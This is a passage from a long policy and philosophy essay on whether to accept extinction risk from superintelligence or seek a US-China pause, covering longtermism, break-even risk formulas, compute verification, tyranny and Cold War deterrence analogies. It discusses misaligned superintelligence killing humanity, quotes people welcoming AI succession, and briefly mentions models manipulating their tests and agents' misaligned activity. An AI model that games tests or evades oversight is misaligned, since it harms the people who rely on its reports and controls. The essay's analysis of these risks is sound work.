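The impersonal view also has a problem, because the number of possible future lives can outweigh every other consideration. Häggström quotes a 2013 claim by Bostrom that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking this literally. The numbers are also uncertain, because the future is astronomically large only if the risk of extinction later falls to almost nothing and stays there. If humanity instead faced a 1% chance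 of extinction every year, it could expect to last only about another century, and preventing one catastrophe would save roughly a hundred years of history.

### Dying out and having died out

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a top moral priority), has examined what would be bad about a superintelligence killing everyone. Torres separates going extinct, the process of dying out, from being extinct, the situation afterwards. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be terrible if it involved suffering and early death, and Torres thinks this is nearly all that would be bad about extinction. Parfit and the longtermists think that being extinct is a further and far larger loss. A few people think being extinct would be an improvement, because it would end human misery and the damage people do to nature, but most of them still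 condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

The two views differ most clearly in an unlikely case. Suppose a superintelligence persuades everyone, with honest arguments, not to have children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Nobody dies early, so someone who cares only about how extinction happens would have no objection, but a longtermist would consider it among the worst things that could happen. If the superintelligence used drones or engineered diseases to kill everyone instead, both would be horrified, though for partly different reasons. Torres adds that the victims might suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, because they would know that nobody they loved and nothing they had worked for would outlast them.

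Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar conclusion in *What's wrong with human extinction?* She is a contractualist, meaning she thinks an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. She considers four objections to extinction: it would stop millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would cause existing people pain or death, and it would traumatise them. She thinks only the last two count, because only they give an actual person grounds to reject a principle that allows extinction. The third objection would apply to a superintelligence that killed everyone. Building one recklessly could therefore be gravely wrong, but the absence of later generations wouldn't make it any more wrong.

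Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge her assumption that possible people can have no such complaint. They draw on an idea from Parfit's late work, that coming into existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. If so, possible people might have some claim on the living, though surely a weaker one than that of a person about to be killed.

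Neither Torres nor Finneron-Burns gives much support to someone who wants to build superintelligence quickly. Leaving out future generations makes extinction less bad, but it doesn't show that a chance of a very long life makes up for a chance of killing eight billion people. Bostrom needs his further assumptions about lifespans to reach that conclusion.

### What people alive today want for the future

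Future generations can also matter because living people care about them. Many people want grandchildren, and want their language, religion or football club to carry on after they die. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, and that many people would lose heart if they knew humanity was about to end. Bostrom's 2026 argument that concern for parents offsets concern for children covers only relatives who are already alive, and no opposing concern offsets a wish for humanity to continue.

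The break-even formula can include this wish. Let L₀ be the value a person puts on the rest of their life without superintelligence, L₁ its value after a successful launch, and W the value they put on humanity's long-term survival. If humanity has a chance s of surviving without superintelligence, and is safe after a successful launch, then launching now is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (L₀ + sW)/(L₁ + W)

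With Bostrom's assumptions and a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk was 44%. If s is 90%, it falls to about 32% for a person who cares about humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own life, and to about 15% for someone who cares ten times as much. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, it's 10%, because launching would have to leave humanity at least as likely to survive as it was before. The weights are invented, but they show that a fairly ordinary attachment to the future lowers the acceptable risk a lot without bringing it near zero.

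### Could AI successors carry on what matters?

Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which needn't be human. If an AI killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with flourishing digital minds, this might not count as an existential catastrophe under that definition. In the later paper *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns points out that philosophers use the word in many different ways, so two people who both want to prevent human extinction may want different things.

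Some people welcome the idea of AI replacing humans, and *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an AI Frontiers essay attacking them, quotes several. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn from trial and error, said human extinction would be "OK" if people really were "holding the universe back". He has also said that "we should not resist succession". Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, thinks "staying perpetually anchored to the human form" is counterproductive for anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe. Larry Page, Google's former chief executive, reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step".

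Sutton gave his reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will end up with the most power. Even if all four claims are true, they show that succession is likely, not that it's good.

A utilitarian has a different reason to welcome it. Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman have argued that digital minds might turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than people do, so a world full of them could contain much more happiness. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and another 5% because they expect it to be fitter to survive. These are his own estimates, not survey results.

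On an impersonal view, good AI successors would make the gamble more attractive. Someone with a break-even risk of 10% would accept 20% if they thought a world of AIs without people would be half as valuable as humanity's future. On a person-affecting view, successors make no difference to the people who die.

A misaligned superintelligence is a poor candidate to succeed humanity. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Faggella interviewed Sutton for a podcast series about creating a "worthy successor", but killing everyone would not make an AI worthy. A misaligned system might feel nothing, or it might fill the universe with suffering. So even people who would happily hand the future to AI have a strong reason to solve alignment first.

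Replacing humanity also wouldn't be necessary. Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans keep the other 0.01%. If the universe is as rich as *Astronomical Waste* suggests, the human share would still be enormous, and the digital minds would give up almost nothing. An AI Frontiers essay objects that nobody can control the outcome so precisely, and that a committed utilitarian might risk human survival to increase total happiness. That danger is real in principle, but the essay's evidence that such people run AI companies consists largely of marriages, friendships and shared houses, and it concedes that perhaps none of the people it names want humanity to die out. Its other objection, that people reasonably care more about those they are connected to, is harder to answer. A parent doesn't have to accept their child's death because a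 stranger would be happier.

### How long to wait

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching with the danger that something else destroys humanity first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as rP is greater than h(1 − P), where P is the current risk from launching, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and h is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Bostrom's 2026 model has nearly the same rule, but uses the chance of a person dying instead of the chance of humanity dying out. The table applies both rules to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. It assumes that a successful launch would end the other dangers, and it doesn't discount the future.

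| What counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 9 years | 19% |
| People alive today, actual death rate | 0.76% | 20 years | 6% |
| Humanity's survival, very dangerous world | 1% | 17 years | 9% |
| Humanity's survival, fairly dangerous world | 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| Humanity's survival, safe world | 0.01% | 60 years | 0.09% |

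The first nine years of waiting are worthwhile in every row because they cut the risk from 50% to 19%. A pause that reduces risk that much is a good idea whether or not future generations count. In a very dangerous world, the impersonal view even favours launching slightly sooner than the person-affecting view does at the actual death rate. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity", and warned that people acting out of self-interest should accept a higher risk.

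The views lead to very different launch dates when safety work is slow. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, people alive today would do best to launch at once using Bostrom's death rate, or after about 25 years using the actual one. In the fairly dangerous world, someone trying to maximise humanity's chance of survival would wait about 170 years, and nearly everyone alive today would die during the wait unless medicine improved without superintelligence.

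A permanent ban on superintelligence differs from a very long pause. On a person-affecting view, a ban gives up for good the long lives that superintelligence might make possible. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, so if a great future requires superintelligence, never building it would be an existential catastrophe. But if humanity has a 90% chance of an equally good future without superintelligence, a ban is better than a launch whose risk can't be reduced to 10%.

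## Why would anyone accept the risk rather than negotiate a pause?

The calculations so far assume that someone can choose the launch date. But a company or government can only control its own actions and guess how its rivals will respond. So a person can think humanity should wait and still believe that trying to negotiate a pause would make things worse.

Some of the people building AI reason this way and accept a risk that they take seriously. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want development to stop, collect several of their statements in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe from AI at 10–25%, which covers more than misaligned superintelligence. Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he thinks it would happen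 without him.

In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models were converging in capability and that none was improving itself fast enough to leave the others behind. His point about self-improvement has held up poorly, because Amodei reports that recursive self-improvement has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. People who doubt the risk, as Sacks and Trump do, can dismiss a pause simply because it has drawbacks, but people who accept the risk have the harder task of showing that seeking a pause is worse than a real chance of catastrophe.

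### A rival would use the time

Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He wants a slowdown that would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His company, Anthropic, likewise argues in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment".

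Requiring the United States to keep its lead limits how long it can pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, the United States couldn't pause fully for that long without losing its lead, unless China slowed down too.

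In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead should be measured in computing power rather than months. The lead in research is only a few months, but the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable, which implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. An American company could therefore slow down, use the time for safety and security, and still match its rival's pace.

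The United States could also run far more copies of its AI than China. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power, China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times China's 0.5. Parrack adds that haste has already set OpenAI back by weeks or months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A lead is worth little if China can steal it, so a slower pace might protect it by giving companies time to improve their security.

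This is a good answer to someone who thinks pacing is too risky for the United States. It is a much weaker argument for a unilateral pause, because a computing advantage can't speed up research that nobody is doing. Parrack also acknowledges that the advantage could shrink if China pooled its computers and American companies couldn't, or if export controls failed. The controls are in some doubt. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe Washington as torn between enforcing them firmly and trading them away in negotiations with China. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei now argues America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supports three bills on the subject.

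A more optimistic essay, *America First*, suggests that only one country can produce a frontier model, so the United States might be able to control the pace of AI by itself. That is hard to reconcile with a six-month lead, unless Chinese companies can follow the frontier but not advance it. If they depend on copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them down too; otherwise, they would overtake the American companies. Nobody can be sure which would happen until American companies slow down, so a short slowdown would be a useful test.

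In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Stefan Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what winning would achieve. He complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei would need to explain how a small advantage in models becomes military domination, when factories, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became so powerful that none of these mattered. This last point is his best, because a misaligned superintelligence would be about as dangerous in California as in Beijing. The rivalry argument therefore depends on the winner having solved alignment, or at least being much more likely to solve it than the loser.

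The argument is also weak against a mutual pause, because China would gain no time if it stopped too. Someone who opposes a deal on these grounds has to believe that China would refuse it or cheat.

### Could anyone check?

Before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. It rates the Chinese government's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low. Chinese officials can easily suspect the same of Washington. A country that pauses while its rival continues in secret could be worse off than if it had never signed an agreement.

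Scher and colleagues have the most detailed answer. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limits are low enough that nobody could train another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could still use existing models.

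Checking compliance with a pause is feasible because training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies make. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and use intelligence agencies, power consumption records and whistleblowers to find those already sold. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would visit to check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. Eventually, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do part of the inspectors' work.

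Counting chips isn't enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and its training could then go entirely unmonitored. If the amount fell sixfold each year, this would happen in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some AI research and check on researchers through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that research.

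They admit the agreement would have serious drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI and America's technological lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to foreign inspectors. It might last for decades. They don't think either government is ready to sign, so they also describe a gradual version that begins with transparency and confidence-building.

Delay is a bigger problem for the plan than could have been known when it was written in 2025. According to the plan, its measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them then. It warned that once an AI could automate much of AI research, limits on training would no longer be enough, and governments would also have to control how people used existing models, which would require much more intrusive checks. Amodei's account of AI building its own successors suggests that the companies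 are close to automating that much research, or have already done so.

Shlomit Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she argues that the two countries need to agree on very little. They could choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models getting better at manipulating their tests. When the signs appeared, both would slow or pause particular kinds of development. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that neither side would try it.

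How easy is enough? Suppose that a successful cheat gains G, that one whose rivals catch it in time loses C, and that they catch it with probability q. Cheating is a bad bet if

q > G/(G + C)

If the penalty for cheating is three times the prize, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. But if the prize is ten times the penalty, the chance has to be above 91%. A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance will think the prize is enormous, and no ordinary sanction will match it, while one that expects a secret superintelligence to kill its own leaders will see hardly any prize. So how much verification a deal needs depends a lot on whether both governments believe in misalignment.

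Some preparation makes sense even for people who expect no deal. The American think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, so that the two governments have the option of a deal if they ever want one.

### Would enforcing a pause lead to tyranny?

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, objects to what enforcing a pause would require. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that people who talk about existential risk should also talk about the risk of a totalitarian world state, because world government is the default solution. For AI, he imagined a government that controlled every computer and logged every keystroke. Thiel describes the danger in religious terms, as an Antichrist who takes power by promising to save people from Armageddon, but the concern doesn't depend on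 his theology, because frightened people do give governments power that they don't always get back.

Trump has voiced a cruder version of the worry. In September, he vowed that the United States would lead in superintelligence and rejected global control of it, as Clark (2026) reported in *Trump: Globalists Will Never Control 'Super Intelligence'*.

Bostrom argues that a strong system for enforcing a pause could push the world in a totalitarian direction, and that a worldwide one could eventually become a global tyranny. If the system were weak, AI development would be left to secret projects and the least cooperative countries. He doesn't think there is an easy way to avoid both dangers.

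Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers they propose, but they think the current path is worse, because if a company builds an aligned superintelligence, perhaps between one and ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. The United States already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. Scher and colleagues think that keeping the new powers narrow, sharing them between countries and opening them to scrutiny could limit further abuse.

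The argument that a race could also end in tyranny works well against people who want to race, but less well against someone who expects power over AI to stay spread among many companies and countries. The proposed agreement would concentrate power too, since it would be run by an executive council whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

How oppressive enforcement would be depends largely on how small a computer inspectors have to watch. Almost nobody keeps half a million dollars' worth of AI chips at home, so a pause that began now would intrude mainly on data centres and AI researchers. Thiel's keystroke logging would become relevant if better methods let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues favour restricting research partly because they say monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.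 The argument from tyranny is therefore weak against a short pause but gets stronger the longer a pause lasts, particularly if research continues.

A tyranny created to prevent superintelligence would at least not have one. It could fall as past tyrannies have, when rulers died, armies changed sides or money ran out. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence might have less to fear from any of these. However, today's AI may already be good enough at surveillance to make a dictatorship last much longer than past ones did.

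### How could a pause backfire?

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely each is. Apart from tyranny, most involve one of four mechanisms.

A pause may move AI development elsewhere instead of stopping it. Less careful companies or less cooperative countries could take over the work, and governments that had signed an agreement could continue in secret. If a pause exempted national security, AI development would shift from civilian companies to armed forces, which would probably pay more attention to destructive uses and accept less public oversight. Accusations of cheating, true or false, could also start a conflict.

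Progress may build up during a pause and arrive all at once afterwards. Suppose governments ban large training runs for three years but allow research to continue, and methods become three times as efficient each year. When the ban ends, the same chips can do the equivalent of 27 times as much training. If companies have also been buying chips, the jump is larger. Bostrom fears this would be more dangerous than steady growth, partly because society would have missed the chance to get used to the models in between.

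A pause, or even a campaign for one, could backfire politically. If a pause comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may refuse another one when they need it. A campaign that predicts disaster can lose credibility when the disaster doesn't arrive, encourage violent extremists, or provoke AI companies into sidelining their own safety researchers. It might also persuade governments that AI is so important that they must race harder.

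Finally, a pause may never end. Bostrom compares humanity to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another moment. Even if everyone were rational, the people in charge at any given time might be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, and by then a new group with the same preference would have replaced them. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but a single international body might face none.

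Scher and colleagues answer some of this. Their plan tracks chips, which makes secret projects harder, and restricts research, which slows the development of better methods. But it leaves existing chips in place, and they acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might need little time to build a superintelligence. Destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen that to a decade or more, but it would make countries much harder to persuade to sign. Their conditions for ending the halt include an alignment field with years of proven success and an established consensus that its methods work. Both are hard to define, so Bostrom's worry about a permanent pause is a fair objection to this plan.

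Bostrom doesn't reject every pause, and he finds one by the leading company relatively attractive. That company could use some of its lead to work on safety, with no new bureaucracy and no chance of a permanent halt, since the pause would end when a competitor caught up. But today's leads are only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were level as they approached dangerous systems, Bostrom thinks both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that their biggest data centres were idle. This would be far more modest than a halt of several decades and would avoid several of the dangers he lists.

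### Would China agree?

Many people in the American debate assume China would refuse a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026), a law professor writing with the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues more specifically that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Amodei wants something close to that, since his kind of pacing preserves America's lead. Scher and colleagues avoid the conflict by accepting the loss of that lead as a drawback of their agreement. Americans who won't accept that loss probably can't have a lasting deal.

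Salib and Goldstein think the United States should threaten to throttle China, most obviously by restricting trade in advanced chips, to get a deal in which both sides slow down. They had already argued for cooperation in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), after a Chinese model matched the performance of OpenAI's o1.

A threat like this could easily backfire. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, treats this as Beijing's main concern and recommends keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest, the opposite of Salib's approach. She has a point about trust, but separate talks give China no new reason to slow down.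 Pressure also works only if China believes Washington will enforce its controls without a deal and lift them if there is one. The current argument over those controls makes both harder to believe.

Chinese suspicion predates AI. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a meeting in Beijing at which an American mentioned that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken over a decade to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," his Chinese counterpart replied. A more practical analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai examines Anthropic's discussion of a conditional pause and concludes that it would require both the United States and China to take part, as well as effective verification. Many Americans say almost exactly the same.

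A few days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. But the warning weakens the claim that only Westerners worry about misalignment. If China's leaders share the worry, they would see less to gain from a secret project.

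The views of Chinese companies are harder to judge. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that these companies now take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. If he's right, they may be close to doing the most dangerous kind of research without accepting the main reason to stop it.

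Before the Washington summit in September, most American experts expected little. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) titled their collection of views *AI Safety - Little Hope for a US-China Deal*. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst dangers. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down, though they had plenty to discuss. The Center for American Progress urged them to discuss pacing anyway. The forecasts were about right, as the two governments have since set up a dialogue and, by Bessent's account, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

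That agreement resembles one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. So China will make promises about AI when they require it to give up little, which is weak evidence that it would accept a pause.

### How likely would success have to be?

A rough calculation shows where these disagreements matter. Let r be the catastrophe probability without a deal and p the probability with one. Let t be the chance that a deal leads to tyranny, and b how bad that would be as a fraction of how bad extinction would be. A failed attempt adds d to the risk, and an attempt succeeds with probability s. If delay itself costs nothing, trying for a deal is better than not trying when

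s(r − p − bt) > (1 − s)d

The left side is the chance of success times what a deal would gain, and the right side is the chance of failure times the harm it would do. Suppose, for illustration, that a deal would cut the risk from 20% to 8% but create a 5% chance of a tyranny half as bad as extinction, and that a failed attempt would add 2 percentage points of risk. Trying is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 17%. The table changes some of these numbers and keeps the rest fixed.

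| What changes | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% |
| A failed attempt adds 5 points of risk | 34% |
| A failed attempt adds half a point of risk | 5% |
| A deal cuts the risk only to 17% | 80% |
| The risk is 5% without a deal and 2% with one | 80% |
| Tyranny is as bad as extinction | 22% |
| Tyranny is as bad as extinction and 12% likely | Never worthwhile |
| The same, but tyranny is 6% likely without a deal | 25% |

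The last row includes the chance of tyranny without a deal, which the inequality leaves out. If tyranny could also arise without a deal, only the increase in its probability should count against a deal. Scher and colleagues think a deal would make tyranny less likely, in which case the possibility of tyranny is a reason to make one.

Delay has a drawback for someone who counts only people alive today and expects superintelligence to give them very long lives. Suppose a deal would postpone an otherwise immediate launch by ten years. At the current death rate, about 7% of people would die before the launch. A living person's chance of reaching a successful launch would rise only from 80% to 85%, and the necessary chance of success would rise from 17% to about 42%. A 20-year deal would lower that person's chance to 79%, so it wouldn't be worth having even if there were no danger of tyranny.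 On this view, a decades-long halt would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk much more, or if medicine could extend lives without superintelligence.

A low chance of success isn't enough to justify refusing to negotiate. If failure does no harm, even a 1% chance is worth taking, provided that the deal would be an improvement. To justify refusing, someone who thinks success is very unlikely also has to believe that failure does real damage, and the damage depends on the kind of failure. Talks that end without a deal, while both countries carry on as before, probably do little harm. The talks since September have produced no pause, but they don't seem to have made a catastrophe more likely. An agreement that one country keeps and the other secretly breaks could be much worse, as could a unilateral halt that the other country ignores. Better verification would reduce that danger, and experiments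 in tracking chips and inspecting data centres would show how much it can achieve.

A person could also refuse a pause because they think the risk is small. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That leaves plenty of room for disagreement, but the survey is now old and there is more recent evidence. Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. This makes it difficult to argue that misalignment is rare, though someone could still argue that it will remain harmless.

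Another possible reason is that a deal wouldn't make AI much safer. Amodei used to think this about pausing. He writes that slowing down to study alignment in 2023 would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, but he now regards the current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Scher and colleagues expect that insight to arrive more slowly, so they want a pause lasting decades. Evidence that safety research makes steady progress when companies have more time would strengthen the case for a short pause, while evidence against this would leave a choice between a very long pause and none.

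The remaining reason is the fear that a deal would do more harm than the catastrophe it might prevent. With the illustrative figures, a deal lowers the probability of catastrophe by 12 percentage points. To reject a deal for this reason, someone who thinks tyranny is as bad as extinction must believe that the deal would make tyranny at least 12 points more likely. If they think tyranny is half as bad, the threshold is 24 points. Thiel is right that the calculation should include this risk, but he hasn't given a number for it. The text of an actual agreement would help in estimating it, particularly the terms on which computers inspectors could search, who would control the inspectors, and what would end the agreement.

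## What did the Cold War argument over the same choice show?

During the Cold War, people also weighed the risk of tyranny against the risk of extinction. The United States relied on nuclear deterrence, threatening to answer a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons. This helped to protect the West from Soviet domination, but it carried some chance of a war that might destroy humanity. Giving up the weapons would probably have made such a war less likely and domination more likely. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) observed that people tended to support the weapons if they feared the Soviets more than war, and to oppose them if they feared war more. Much of today's argument about AI and China divides people in a similar way.

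### Red or dead

In April 1958, the American philosopher Sidney Hook published "Foreign Policy for Survival" in *The New Leader*, an anti-communist magazine. The magazine sent it to Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, according to BRACERS (2004), the catalogue of Russell's letters. Russell's reply appeared on 26 May, followed by a rejoinder from Hook.

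*Christianity Today* quoted a report in *Time* that Russell and the writer Philip Toynbee expected nuclear disarmament to bring communist domination, and preferred that to the prospect of nuclear war. Russell later wrote in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that Hook considered Russian rule of the world so dreadful that human extinction would be better.

Hook was less keen on the gamble than that suggests. Writing in *Partisan Review*, Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to think that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender. He argued that the balance of terror was keeping the peace and might continue to do so until both sides disarmed under proper controls. If the West disarmed alone, he thought, it might end up "both Red and Dead". He did not want a war, but he was willing to risk one for what he described as the freedom to say "no" to tyranny. Russell valued that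 freedom too, but he would not risk the human race for it. In a BBC conversation published as *The nature of liberal civilization*, he told Hook that liberty was worth running real risks for.

Russell and Hook also disagreed about whether humanity could recover from a tyranny. Russell argued that nobody knows the future, which might be immensely better than the past as long as people survive. His example was the Mongol Empire, where only a generation separated the horrible Genghis Khan from the admirable Kublai Khan. He admitted that Hook could have found many counterexamples, and he appealed to hope, conceding that this "was not a logical argument". There is a related logical argument, though, because people might recover from tyranny but can't recover from extinction. Its strength depends on how likely recovery is.

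Hook thought successful resistance very unlikely if the tyrants had a monopoly of nuclear weapons. People who resisted Hitler could look to countries that were still free. Hook argued that a communist world government could order a town to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed, and that people who had disarmed to avoid destruction would have the same reason to obey. This argument is better than any in Russell's summary of Hook's position, and it applies at least as well to a ruler with an obedient superintelligence.

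Soviet rule in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989 and the Soviet Union in 1991, which gives Russell some support. But the Soviet Union never had the monopoly that Hook feared, and there were always free countries outside it. The absence of a nuclear war also doesn't show that deterrence was a good bet. If the chance of one had been 1% a year, humanity would have had about a two-in-three chance of avoiding one in the 42 years between the first Soviet bomb and the Soviet collapse.

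The German philosopher Karl Jaspers reached a position closer to Hook's in a long 1958 book on the atom bomb. According to Andren, Jaspers warned that nuclear war might soon end humanity but still hoped that people could avoid it. He thought totalitarianism was a comparable danger because it threatened to leave people without a life worth living. He therefore allowed that it might be right to risk humanity's existence to resist it, though he offered no formula for deciding when. McMahan replies to this kind of view that most people living under Soviet domination did find their lives worth living.

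Russell also questioned anyone's right to impose the "death penalty" on people who disagree with them about communism, in a passage from his book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* quoted in the Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter*. *Quick and the Dead* (1958) likewise distinguishes choosing death for oneself from choosing suicide for the human race. McMahan later used this point against people who defended the nuclear gamble in the name of freedom. Someone who would rather die than live under Soviet rule could still choose death after a Soviet victory, but a nuclear war would give no choice to someone who would rather live. He also rejected the argument that people who would die for their country should accept the risk of nuclear destruction, since a soldier may be willing to die only because other people will survive.

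### A likelier disaster or a worse one?

In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka tried to show that deterrence could be justified even though nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination. He thought people could rank the two disasters by probability and by severity but had no reliable figures for either, so the usual method of multiplying each harm by its probability wouldn't work. He also rejected the rule of choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, which ignores probability. He instead proposed the Disaster Avoidance Principle, which is to choose the policy with the lowest total chance of disaster. He thought war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarmament, so the principle favoured deterrence.

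McMahan pointed out that this doesn't follow. War could still happen after disarmament, and domination could still happen under deterrence, so Kavka needed to compare those probabilities too. The invented figures below show the problem, assuming the two disasters never happen together.

| Policy | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence, low risk of war | 2% | 1% | 3% |
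| Deterrence, high risk of war | 9% | 3% | 12% |
| Disarmament | 0.5% | 10% | 10.5% |

Kavka assumed that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament. This is true in both versions of deterrence, but his principle favours deterrence only when the risk of war is low. The two versions can't be distinguished by rankings alone, so anyone using the principle needs some of the numbers it was meant to make unnecessary.

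The principle also counts a percentage point of nuclear war the same as a percentage point of domination, though everyone in the argument agreed that the two disasters weren't equally bad. In the low-risk version, ordinary expected value favours disarmament if nuclear war is more than six times as bad as domination, and for anyone who counts future generations it could easily be worse than that. Kavka did accept a limit to the principle. McMahan quotes him as saying that if war is likely under deterrence, avoiding disaster becomes "a rather forlorn hope" and avoiding the worst disaster matters more.

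McMahan's own rule was that it's better to reduce the chance of the much worse disaster, unless doing so raises the chance of the lesser one by significantly more. He thought this favoured unilateral disarmament, but accepted that it might not if Soviet domination were almost certain to follow. People who defend racing China to superintelligence could use Kavka's principle, but it doesn't always support racing. It would favour the illustrative deal in the last section, which cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 8% and created a 5% risk of tyranny, because the total chance of disaster fell from 20% to 13%.

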